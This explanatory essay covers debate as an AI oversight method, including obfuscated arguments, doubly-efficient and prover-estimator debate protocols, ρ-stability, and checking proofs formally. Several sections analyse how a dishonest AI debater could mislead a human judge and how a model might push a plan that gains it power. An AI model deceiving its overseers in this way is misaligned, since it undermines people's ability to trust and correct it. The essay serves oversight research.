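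In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes described the same difficulty for AI systems. During training, a model may come to rely on a rule of thumb because it seemed sensible and kept working. In principle, the model could defend the rule in a debate by reporting how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge either figure. But an efficient model would not have kept those records. Neither debater would have the figures, so neither could tell which half to challenge.

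In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes also mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate between two languages without seeing any translated sentences. Such a system might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument that the translation is right. She thought such examples were easy to come up with but said they might be relatively rare.

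The gap may also be smaller for AI systems than for people. Barnes suggested to Filan that humans may throw away their reasoning once they are done with it because keeping it hasn't been especially useful to them. Debate rewards a system for explaining its reasoning convincingly, so training might produce systems whose reasoning is easier to explain. She had no experiment to support this and offered it only as a hope.

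### When the honest side can show that a flaw would have been found

A judge can tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one if they have good reason to believe that the opponent would have found any flaw, as with the skilled code reviewer in the earlier example.

The proof behind a primality test, from the debate about factoring RSA-2048, may be another such case, since a mistake in it should be much easier to find than the factors. Barnes told Filan that the proof isn't very long. In 2025 she added that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly decide whether a proposed lemma (a smaller result used in a proof) is correct. They have nothing similar for deciding whether a range of numbers contains a factor.

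An opponent who can find flaws makes δ in the inequality above much larger. Suppose the opponent finds the error in 95 per cent of flawed proofs. A judge who accepts a proof unless the opponent finds an error will then accept every sound proof and only 5 per cent of the flawed ones. When the opponent can only guess, as with the claims about ranges of factors, δ stays small.

The primality example is less useful than it looks, because the judge could probably verify every step of the honest argument. A reader of the 2020 post asked why the judge couldn't do this. Running Fermat's test on a 2,048-bit number takes about two thousand squarings and some further multiplications, which take an ordinary computer well under a second. The proof of Fermat's theorem fits on a page. The argument is small enough to pass the checkability rule regardless of the opponent's skill.

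If an argument is too large to check in full, the judge needs evidence that the opponent could find a flaw in it. Using two copies of the same model provides some evidence, because the copies should know the same things. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if only the first debater knows where the flaw is, and Irving replied that the protocol assumes the opponent knows what the first debater knows. A stronger or very different model might be able to make arguments that its opponent couldn't defend against. But equal knowledge is not enough, because two copies of a model can be equally unable to factor a number, and finding the flaw may require factoring it.

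Barnes hopes for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know which branch of an argument contains a flaw. A judge could then trust an argument that is long and fragile in the form people read, as long as the debaters have a faster way to navigate it. This would let the judge accept some true claims that the rule rejects. It would not help when a system knows something but humans could not understand any argument for it.

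### Soundness was always available

The protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe in their post stops a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of how serious the obfuscation problem is. When another commenter, Jacob Pfau, asked why, she replied that she had always thought of obfuscation as "a completeness problem". In their 2020 post, she and Christiano had asked how to distinguish a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. They had not denied that a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As far as she could see, the new protocol did not solve the examples in that post.

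In their 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that favours the correct answer whenever a model can efficiently find it, with a manageable number of human judgments. They wrote that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments small or robust enough to verify. A judge who ignores all other arguments avoids being misled by them, but also gives up much of what the model knows, which was the reason for holding debates. When explaining the rules of the physics debates, Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

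Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the rejection of true claims as a loss of usefulness, not of safety. That view is harder to defend when the true claim is a warning. Barnes gave Filan an example in which one model recommends a plan and another objects that the plan would give the first model a lot of power. The judge rejects the plan if the second model can substantiate the objection, but approves it if the model can't and the plan otherwise looks good.

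If the warning is true but rests only on a long, fragile argument, a judge who follows the checkability rule will ignore it and may approve a dangerous plan. The judge could guard against this by requiring the first model to show, under the same rule, that its plan is safe. But then the judge will also reject safe plans whose safety is too complicated to check.

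## Which long arguments do formal debate protocols accept, and which true ones do they give up?

The rules of a debate partly determine how many safe plans and true warnings the judge has to reject. For some rules, researchers have proved which arguments an honest debater can win with. Doubly-efficient debate accepts long arguments, even fragile ones that a few errors would ruin, but the debaters must write them out in full. Prover-estimator debate lets them leave most of an argument unwritten, but makes it hard to win with a fragile one.

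### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a protocol that in its simplest form has three steps:

1. Alice, who defends an answer, writes out every step of the reasoning behind it.
2. Bob, who disputes the answer, points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

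Each step must be small enough for a person to judge, and both debaters must be able to predict that person's judgment. Bob can then go through Alice's text line by line and find any mistake. A proof with a million lines can fail because of one bad line, but Bob will point to that line and the judge will read only that one. D in the checkability rule is therefore close to 100 per cent, even though the argument is long and fragile.

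This deals with the debate about RSA-2048. The honest debater can write out the primality test, but the dishonest one would have to write a line for every candidate factor in the ranges. There are more than 10<sup>300</sup> candidates, so the dishonest debater cannot write the argument out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that if the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps of reasoning, that is about 20 million steps. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

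The judge's time is not the main obstacle to accepting long arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice's reasoning is a circuit of about a million two-input logic gates. She writes down the output of every gate, and Bb gives the number of a gate whose output he disputes. The judge reads that number (20 bits), the gate's output and its two inputs (one bit each), 23 bits in all. But Alice still has to work out a million outputs, and Bob has to check them.

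### Steps that people disagree about

People don't always agree on whether a step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. She leaves one out and estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. Bob objects, so a group of people assess the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

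Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the proof needs a limit on their total effect, set by a number K. If no single judgment's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε. The number of opinions the judge must collect about the disputed step grows with K<sup>2</sup>.

Fragile arguments have a large K. If all 900 of an argument's judgments must be right, K can be about 900. The protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, or 30 in this case. The constants are also large. Even with K = 1, the published version requires about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, although a proof of this kind doesn't need small constants.

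So a written-out argument can be long and fragile if its steps have definite answers, as in mathematics or much of programming. If the steps are matters of opinion, the argument must also be robust.

### From PSPACE and NEXP down to MA

Written-out arguments cover fewer questions than debate could settle in the original theory. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every question in PSPACE and, if they can cross-examine copies of each other, every question in the larger class NEXP. A "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that a computer could check, but the proof may be exponentially long. For a 300-bit question, it could have around 2<sup>300</sup> steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

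The grandmaster's claim about checkmate shows why debaters with unlimited computing power can settle so many claims. If the checkmate took twenty moves instead of ten, there would be about 3.5 billion lines of play. Two perfect players could settle the claim by playing one line, because Black would choose an escape if there were one. In doubly-efficient debate, the grandmaster would have to write out all 3.5 billion.

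Real debaters can't search trees of that size, and obfuscated arguments rely on this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore limit Alice to arguments whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the question. She can then prove answers to questions in NP if human judgments are always the same, or in MA if they vary and K stays small. A simpler suggestion from 2020, that debaters write their full arguments in advance, was also limited to MA. Most complexity theorists expect MA to be smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

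MA still includes many arguments with thousands of steps, such as an AI system's case that a plan it proposes will work. The 2023 paper suggests that such cases are arguably the most important ones for safety. The protocol gives up claims that a system can establish quickly but can't justify in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of rules of thumb a language model learns in training. They may be quick to use, but a version that people could judge might be as long as the training data.

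Alice could write much less by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If her own reasoning takes a thousand steps, and each would take a thousand smaller steps to justify to a person, she would write 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this brings back obfuscation, because Bob may not know which of her thousand steps to dispute.

The same post discusses a repair in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. In the factoring debate, for example, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask her which ranges contain them. He would already know the answer, while she would have to factor the number. The test works only if Bob can make a similar problem with an answer he knows and Alice doesn't, and the post also describes cases where the approach fails.

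### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Prover-estimator debate allows this kind of selective expansion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. In outline, a debate with d rounds goes like this:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A random draw with Bob's probability gives "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
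2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false. A rule agreed in advance, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", turns the results into a verdict on the claim. If the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice named, she earns the difference times the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
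5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim. In the end, a person judges the last one, and Alice wins or loses the difference between that judgment and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns, and the stakes rise each round. Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If Bob gave the claim a 20 per cent chance but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90 per cent, Alice can earn about 70 points on average for having said that 20 was too low.

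Alice gains nothing from an obfuscated argument unless she knows more than Bob about where its flaw is, because Bob only has to be appropriately unsure.

### ρ-stability and a drug with twelve trials

An honest Alice can rely on winning only if Bob can't deny a true claim by slightly doubting each of its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever all his probabilities for the subclaims are within ε of the truth, his probability for the claim itself is within ρε of the truth. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

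Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of twelve trials are sound and favourable, and eight of them are. At least two of the eight would have to be unsound to change the conclusion. If Bob gives each of them a probability ε of being unsound, the expected number of unsound trials is 8ε. The chance that at least two are unsound is therefore no more than half of that:

8ε / 2 = 4ε

Bob can reach this maximum by saying that, if anything is wrong, exactly two of the eight trials are unsound and every pair is equally likely. Each trial belongs to a quarter of the pairs, so a 5 per cent doubt about each trial supports at most a 20 per cent doubt about the drug. That makes ρ 4, the value Li and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority of published papers. It doesn't depend on the number of trials, and would still be 4 with 200 favourable trials out of 300.

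The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. If the drug debate has one round of splitting, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening draw, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human judgment. Suppose the drug works and Alice says so. The table gives her average earnings for three ways Bob could respond.

| Bob's probabilities | Opening draw | Consistency check | Human judgment | Total |
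|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug, 100% for each good trial | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% for the drug, 100% for each good trial | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| 20% for the drug, 80% for each good trial | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

Bob saves 0.05 at the start by denying that the drug works, but he later loses 0.2 as a result, either by contradicting himself or by being wrong about a trial that a person then judges. Because the stakes rise as fast as a doubt can grow between levels, postponing the admission doesn't reduce his loss. Bob does best by telling the truth, and Alice then earns 1/16.

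### Both halves of the theorem

The main theorem has a completeness half and a soundness half. For completeness, Alice needs a ρ-stable way of splitting the claim, and she has to know the right answer to every subclaim that comes up. If she is honest, her expected reward is then at least

1 / ρ<sup>d+1</sup>

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. The guarantee fails on a small share of questions if she lacks a stable split or the right answers for those.

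Requiring Alice to know the answers is enough to exclude some true claims. She may be sure that RSA-2048 has factors, but she could not argue this by splitting the number line into ranges unless she knew which ranges contain them.

For soundness, consider any strategy that Alice might use, and let c be the share of questions on which her main answer is right. There is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

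c / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η

where η is an error that he can reduce by using more computation. This half doesn't require stability, or that Alice know the answers to her subclaims. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, honest and stable arguments earn 1/4,096 on average. If Alice lies on a tenth of the questions, she earns at most 0.9/4,096 + η. Honesty is sure to pay better only if η is below about 1/41,000.

Bob can achieve this with a circuit (a network of simple operations) whose size is at most proportional to

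q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × n × d<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>

where n is the length of the question in bits. He may also run a copy of Alice at any point in the circuit. The exponential factor is there because Bob may have to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. For the twelve drug trials, 2<sup>36</sup> is about 69 billion, so the theorem is useful mainly when each claim has only a few subclaims.

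The soundness guarantee also concerns only Alice's average reward over many questions, so she may still win with a false answer to a particular one. The proof shows that a Bob of the stated size exists, but it constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth, which nobody can do without already knowing the answers. Experiments would have to show whether training would find him.

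### The error in the 2025 version

The 2025 version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability limited how far Bob could be from the truth about each subclaim given the results of the earlier ones. The corrected definition limits his error in each subclaim's overall probability and lets him group the failures as he likes.

In the drug example, suppose Bob may doubt each of the eight good trials by 1 per cent. Under the old definition, the chance of a trial failing had to stay at 1 per cent even if another had already failed. The chance of two or more failures was then at most about 0.27 per cent, so Bob's doubt about the drug was smaller than his doubt about any single trial. Without that requirement, he can say that failures come in pairs, which raises his doubt about the drug to 4 per cent while his overall doubt about each trial stays at 1 per cent.

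The 2025 theorem required an error about a claim to be less than half as large as the errors about its subclaims. The corrected theorem lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, but Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ or the number of levels increases.

### Why a true argument can lose

In a chain, the main claim holds only if all q subclaims are true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then certain that the main claim is false, but gives each subclaim only a 1/q chance of being false. This makes ρ equal to q, the largest value possible with q subclaims.

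Suppose Alice has a correct four-level argument in which each claim is split into ten subclaims, but the protocol has set the stakes for arguments with ρ = 4. Bob says the main claim is certainly false and gives each of its subclaims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses, he says there is a 10 per cent chance that exactly one of its ten parts is false, which makes each part 99 per cent likely to be true. His probabilities for the next two levels are 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. Because his probabilities are consistent at every level, Alice earns nothing until a person confirms the last statement, and then she gets 0.0001. If her argument had been stable, she would have earned at least 1/1,024, or nearly ten times as much.

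Now suppose one of the 10,000 statements at the bottom is false and nobody knows which. Bob should give exactly the same probabilities. The two debates will almost always look identical to the judge, even though Bob is lying about the correct chain and honest about the obfuscated one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore accept that honest debaters will lose with unstable arguments. They write that their protocol "errs on the side of safety" and must do so because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for a claim, even if she has many unstable ones, and training should teach her to use the stable one. She may be able to build it from independent pieces of evidence.

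In October 2026, Li and colleagues made this rejection an explicit rule. In their protocol, Alice says whether each subclaim is true, and Bob calculates ρ from her answers. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately, even if all her answers are right. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person checks a leaf. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't have to know which are false.

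An honest Alice who stays within the limit always wins. If her main answer is false, each debate has a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> of catching her. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average as in prover-estimator debate. Suppose an argument has five levels, with twelve subclaims at each split, and Alice says that eight of the twelve are true. The whole tree has 248,832 leaves, but each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, so about 3,070 debates give at least a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

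### The price of a chain

For a chain, ρ is q, so an honest prover's guaranteed reward in prover-estimator debate is 1/q<sup>d+1</sup>. A chain that splits in two at each of ten levels (q = 2, d = 10) has 1,024 leaves and a guaranteed reward of 1/2,048. If Bob picked branches at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he would catch a single false leaf once in 1,024 debates on average. In this case, prover-estimator debate gives no stronger a signal than the simpler recursive protocol.

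Estimating the probabilities could also take more computation than checking the whole argument. η has to be smaller than the reward to distinguish honesty from lying, so 1/η<sup>2</sup> is more than 4 million, over 4,000 times the number of leaves. The factor q × 2<sup>3q</sup> × d<sup>2</sup> multiplies this by another 12,800, before accounting for the length of the question.

This comparison uses the theorem's upper bound on the computation Bob needs, and he may need much less. If Alice hides one false leaf at random, he only needs to divide his doubt equally among the subclaims, which takes almost no computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small his circuit could be in general. So the theorem guarantees no saving in computation over checking every leaf, but it doesn't prove that a chain needs more.

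Li and colleagues prove that black-box judgment needs a minimum number of answers. To be right about this chain at least 95 per cent of the time, the judge and an honest Bob need at least 922 answers for its 1,024 leaves, including Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. Li and colleagues' protocol needs about 3,070 debates to catch a false leaf 95 per cent of the time, so checking the whole chain would be less work.

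Arranging the same 1,024 steps in a different tree doesn't help:

| Subclaims per split | Levels | Guaranteed honest reward | 2<sup>3q</sup> in Bob's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 32 | 2 | 1 in 32,768 | about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Alice can easily write out 1,024 steps, so she could use doubly-efficient debate instead, as long as the steps have definite answers. But an argument that splits in two at each of forty levels has about a trillion steps, which she probably can't write out. Prover-estimator debate guarantees her a reward of only about one in 2.2 trillion for it. If she has no other argument for the claim, neither protocol gives her a practical way to win.

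### Which of the 2025 objections still apply

Readers who discussed the protocol in 2025 were responding to the earlier definition of stability. One objected that it ruled out every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof whose steps must all be correct. The objection was right at the time, because the earlier definition required errors to shrink from level to level. The corrected definition allows such chains of steps, but the guaranteed reward falls so fast with depth that the correction makes little practical difference for long chains.

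Another example from that discussion was whether the largest human is a man. The answer could depend on whether a random man is more likely than not to be larger than a random woman. If that probability were close to 50 per cent, a tiny change in it could reverse the answer, because even a slight average difference matters a great deal among billions of people. The correction doesn't help with near-ties like this. For example, if 50 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is still 50.

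Barnes's objection that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020 also remains valid. The correction fixes the proof only for stable arguments, and it does not show how many real questions have such arguments.

One reader raised a concern unrelated to stability. Suppose people tend to believe cheerful statements and doubt gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make people's judgments contradict each other. Bob would then have to disagree with the human judge or contradict himself, and Alice could benefit either way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list systematic human error among the problems a better protocol should address.

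## Can a true but uncheckable argument be reworked so that it passes?

An honest debater whose only argument is long and fragile can look for a better way to support the same claim. She could back up each step with independent evidence, or show that she can reliably judge the kind of subclaim the argument depends on. In some subjects, she could turn the argument into a formal proof and have a computer check it.

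### Several lines of evidence for each step

Suppose an argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and the evidence for each step is right 90 per cent of the time. If the steps fail independently, the whole argument holds only 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose Alice, the debater defending the claim, finds five separate lines of evidence for each step, each 90 per cent reliable, and the judge goes with the majority. The majority is wrong about a step only if at least three of the five lines are wrong. The chance of that is

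10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00856

The 10 and the 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four lines are wrong. The chance of getting one step wrong falls from 10 per cent to 0.86 per cent, and the chance that all 30 steps hold rises to 77 per cent. With nine lines per step, the chance that all 30 hold rises to 97 per cent. In the 1950s, John von Neumann used majority votes in this way to show how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts.

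The gain depends on the lines failing independently. In the table below, each line is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but in some rows a shared fault makes all five wrong together. The last column assumes that different steps fail independently.

| Evidence for each step | Chance of a mistake about one step | Chance that all 30 steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 10% | 4% |
| Five lines, no shared fault | 0.86% | 77% |
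| Five lines, 1% chance of a shared fault | 1.6% | 61% |
| Five lines, 5% chance of a shared fault | 5.1% | 21% |
| Five lines that only ever fail together | 10% | 4% |
| Five lines that only ever fail three at a time | 16.7% | 0.4% |

If there is a 5 per cent chance of a shared fault, Alice cannot get a step's error below 5 per cent, even by adding a thousand more lines.

The last row shows that a majority can do worse than a single line. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves that the error rate of a majority of five is at most a third of the sum of the five separate error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. The limit holds because a wrong majority needs at least three wrong votes. With five error rates of 10 per cent, the limit is a third of 50, or 16.7 per cent.

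Five answers from one AI model to the same question are unlikely to be independent votes. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) treats repeated answers to a question as sharing a hidden success rate, so some questions are hard for every call. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time on nine questions in ten, and 18 per cent of the time on the tenth. A single call is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall. A majority of five calls is still wrong about 9.6 per cent of the time, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the hard questions.

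### What the theory still says about redundancy

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a theorem based on von Neumann's idea. If every human judgment in an argument had enough independent evidence behind it, Alice could replace each judgment with a majority vote and get a stable argument. For a question of length n whose full argument had n<sup>c</sup> steps and d levels, the number of pieces of evidence she might need for each judgment grew as c<sup>d</sup>. With c = 3 and d = 5, that is 243 pieces, before any constant factor.

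Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this theorem out of their July 2026 revision and gave no reason. It could not have stayed as it was, because it said that errors would at least halve from one level to the next, and under the corrected definition they can grow. For example, if five lines of evidence all support a step, Bob can say that they fail only in groups of exactly three, which makes his doubt about the step 5/3 times his doubt about each line.

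The revision still guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward, but that minimum does not rise when she adds evidence. If her argument is a chain of ten steps, her guaranteed reward is 1/100 with one round of splitting. If she adds a second round in which five lines of evidence support each step, the guarantee falls to 1/1,000, because the guarantee depends on the most fragile level and the number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that the person judging the last statement is right, so it leaves out the human mistakes that extra evidence would correct.

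To benefit from redundancy, the judge needs an outside reason to believe that the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking people about the pieces one at a time cannot show that they are. The judge has to know something about where the evidence came from, or the debaters have to debate its origin too.

If a judge counts five copies of one mistake as five independent lines of argument, a false claim can pass, which is more dangerous than rejecting a true one.

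Encoding an argument as a polynomial adds redundancy without new evidence, but checking the encoding still requires knowing which leaves are false. Write the truth values of an argument's 1,024 leaves as 1s and 0s, and take the polynomial of degree at most 1,023 that passes through all of them. If Alice says that every leaf is true, her polynomial is the constant 1. If one leaf is false, the true polynomial is different, and the two can agree at no more than 1,023 points. With arithmetic modulo a prime near one million, a judge who compared them at a random point would see a difference about 99.9 per cent of the time. But somebody has to compute the true value at that point, and it depends on all the leaves, including the false one that nobody can identify. Prover-estimator debate rules out this method by requiring Alice to know the answers to her subclaims.

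### Testing the claimant with planted problems

If Alice shows that she can answer subclaims of a certain kind, a judge has more reason to trust an argument built from them. Bob is usually a copy of the same model, so he presumably has the same abilities and would probably have noticed a false subclaim.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing this with problems whose answers Bob has planted. The protocol goes roughly like this:

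1. Alice writes out her argument, including her answers to subclaims that a person could not judge directly.
2. Bob either disputes one of her steps, or makes up a similar problem with an answer he knows and puts it to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.
3. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may move the debate to his own problem. If the copy answers "I don't know", he has to dispute a step in Alice's argument after all.
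4. The debaters break the chosen problem down further until a person can judge the disputed step.

In the factoring debate, Bob asks the copy about a range that contains one of the two primes he multiplied. If the copy claims that the range contains no factor, as Alice did about her own ranges, Bob can refute the claim by naming the prime.

This works only if the copy can't tell Bob's problems from the ones that come up in the debate. Otherwise it could be careful only with Bob's.

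Passing a few tests would not be enough to rescue a long, fragile argument. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and Bob wrongly doubts 1 per cent of true ones. He will raise about ten false alarms and, unless he is more confident about the real flaw, will probably dispute the wrong step. To have a 95 per cent chance of raising no false alarms, he can wrongly doubt at most one true step in about 19,500. To show that he is that reliable, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, he would have to get through about 58,000 planted problems without a mistake. A computer could run that many tests for problems like factoring, where checking an answer takes one multiplication.

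### Problems that Bob can't plant

Creating a problem together with its solution is sometimes as hard as solving a given problem. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The fastest known way to get a chosen output is to try one input after another. The debaters receive a string x and have to find a string w such that the hash of the two together matches a fixed target. Bitcoin miners compete on puzzles of this kind.

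To plant a solved puzzle, Bob would have to find a pair of strings that hits the target, which is hard. If the target fixes 100 bits of the output, he would need about 10<sup>30</sup> tries.

Planting becomes easy if the target is part of the question instead of fixed in advance. Bob can then choose x and w at random, calculate their hash and announce the result as the target. He knows a solution, but the target looks random to anyone who hasn't seen w. So whether a test is possible can depend on a detail that doesn't affect how hard the problem is to solve.

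The post also describes a trick that would let Bob plant an answer to any problem of this general type. He picks a random problem and a random candidate answer. If the candidate is right, he poses the problem unchanged, and if it is wrong, he poses the opposite problem, for which the candidate is right.

Alice can quickly tell whether a road map has a route between two towns that is at most 50 kilometres long and visits no place twice. If Bob's random route is longer than 50 kilometres, he asks whether there is a route longer than 50 kilometres, already knowing that there is. But nobody knows a fast way to answer that question for large maps in general. An honest Alice who can always find the shortest route could therefore fail the test.

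A reader of the post raised the simpler objection that the copy of Alice could just answer "I don't know". The rules don't penalize this answer, and it may be true. An honest Alice might know the factors of the number in the debate for some special reason but not know how to factor Bob's number.

The reply was that a judge would need reason to think the two problems are equally hard. If they are, and Alice keeps answering "I don't know", she probably can't answer the original subclaims either. But nobody knew how to state that similarity in a useful way, so the protocol did not yet work.

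Bob may not need planted problems when extra effort gradually improves an answer, as in a search for the best design of a part. He can use more computing time than Alice did, and the judge can see whether the answer changes. Factoring gives no partial results, because a search through the ranges finds nothing useful until it finds a factor.

### Kempe's map and Kepler's oranges

In mathematics, a debater may not need independent evidence or tests if they can write a proof that a computer can check. Two cases show why mathematicians wanted such proofs.

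From 1879 to 1890, mathematicians accepted Kempe's mistaken proof that four colours are enough for any map. Kempe freed up a colour for a country by swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring countries. When the country had five neighbours, he sometimes needed two swaps. Either swap works alone, but the first can alter the chain that the second depends on.

The four-colour theorem, which Kempe's readers had believed because of a bad argument, turned out to be true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005.

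In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson, consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. The journal published a shortened version in 2005.

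Under the checkability rule, the journal would have had to wait. The referees were confident in the proof, but they could not check the calculations, so they may have had little chance of finding a fatal error in them.

Hales started the Flyspeck project to write the whole proof in a form a computer could check. His team finished in August 2014, sixteen years after his announcement, and published the formal proof in 2017. A single bad step would still invalidate the proof, but a program checks every step, so the judge no longer has to estimate how many errors a search would miss.

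### What a proof assistant leaves to the judge

Flyspeck used proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. But Lean, the proof assistant that AI companies mostly use, lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. The judge has to confirm that no such gaps remain, that the author has added no assumptions, and that the formal statement matches the claim in the debate. The formal statement is easy to get wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless statement about differences can be weaker than it looks.

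*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes a proof checker as a program that outputs true, false, or a question mark when it has no valid proof either way. This is close to the strictest form of the checkability rule. Most mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because the distribution of primes makes it very likely, but a checker would still return a question mark.

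The paper aims to formalise a different program, which would take whatever arguments are available and always give a best guess about the probability of a statement. Such a program could use the evidence about primes, but its output would not be as certain as a proof.

### The AI-written mathematics of 2026

AI systems have recently produced many proofs that people struggle to check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean version of each argument, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of them contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

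The release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

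The first problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it also revised fourteen others to repair proofs and correct claims. Accounts differ on who found the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, based on OpenAI's own account, while Infobae's November article, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

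Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because the checking had barely begun. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a formally verified proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which made up more than half of the total.

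If Sutherland is right, a judge who gives no weight to the unchecked manuscripts will ignore many true theorems. But accepting them all because most are probably right would mean accepting some false ones too, without knowing which. In mathematics, ignoring true theorems is the easier mistake to fix, because the theorems remain available and OpenAI has said it will keep adding Lean proofs and corrections.

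Adding those proofs may no longer take years. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its model spent 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. The mathematician Ken Ono told Axios, in *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), that his company's system had in some cases gone from an open research problem to a machine-checked proof in about 24 hours. These are companies' accounts of their own systems, and the proofs may be much smaller than Hales's. But if formalisation keeps getting faster, the rule will reject fewer true mathematical claims.

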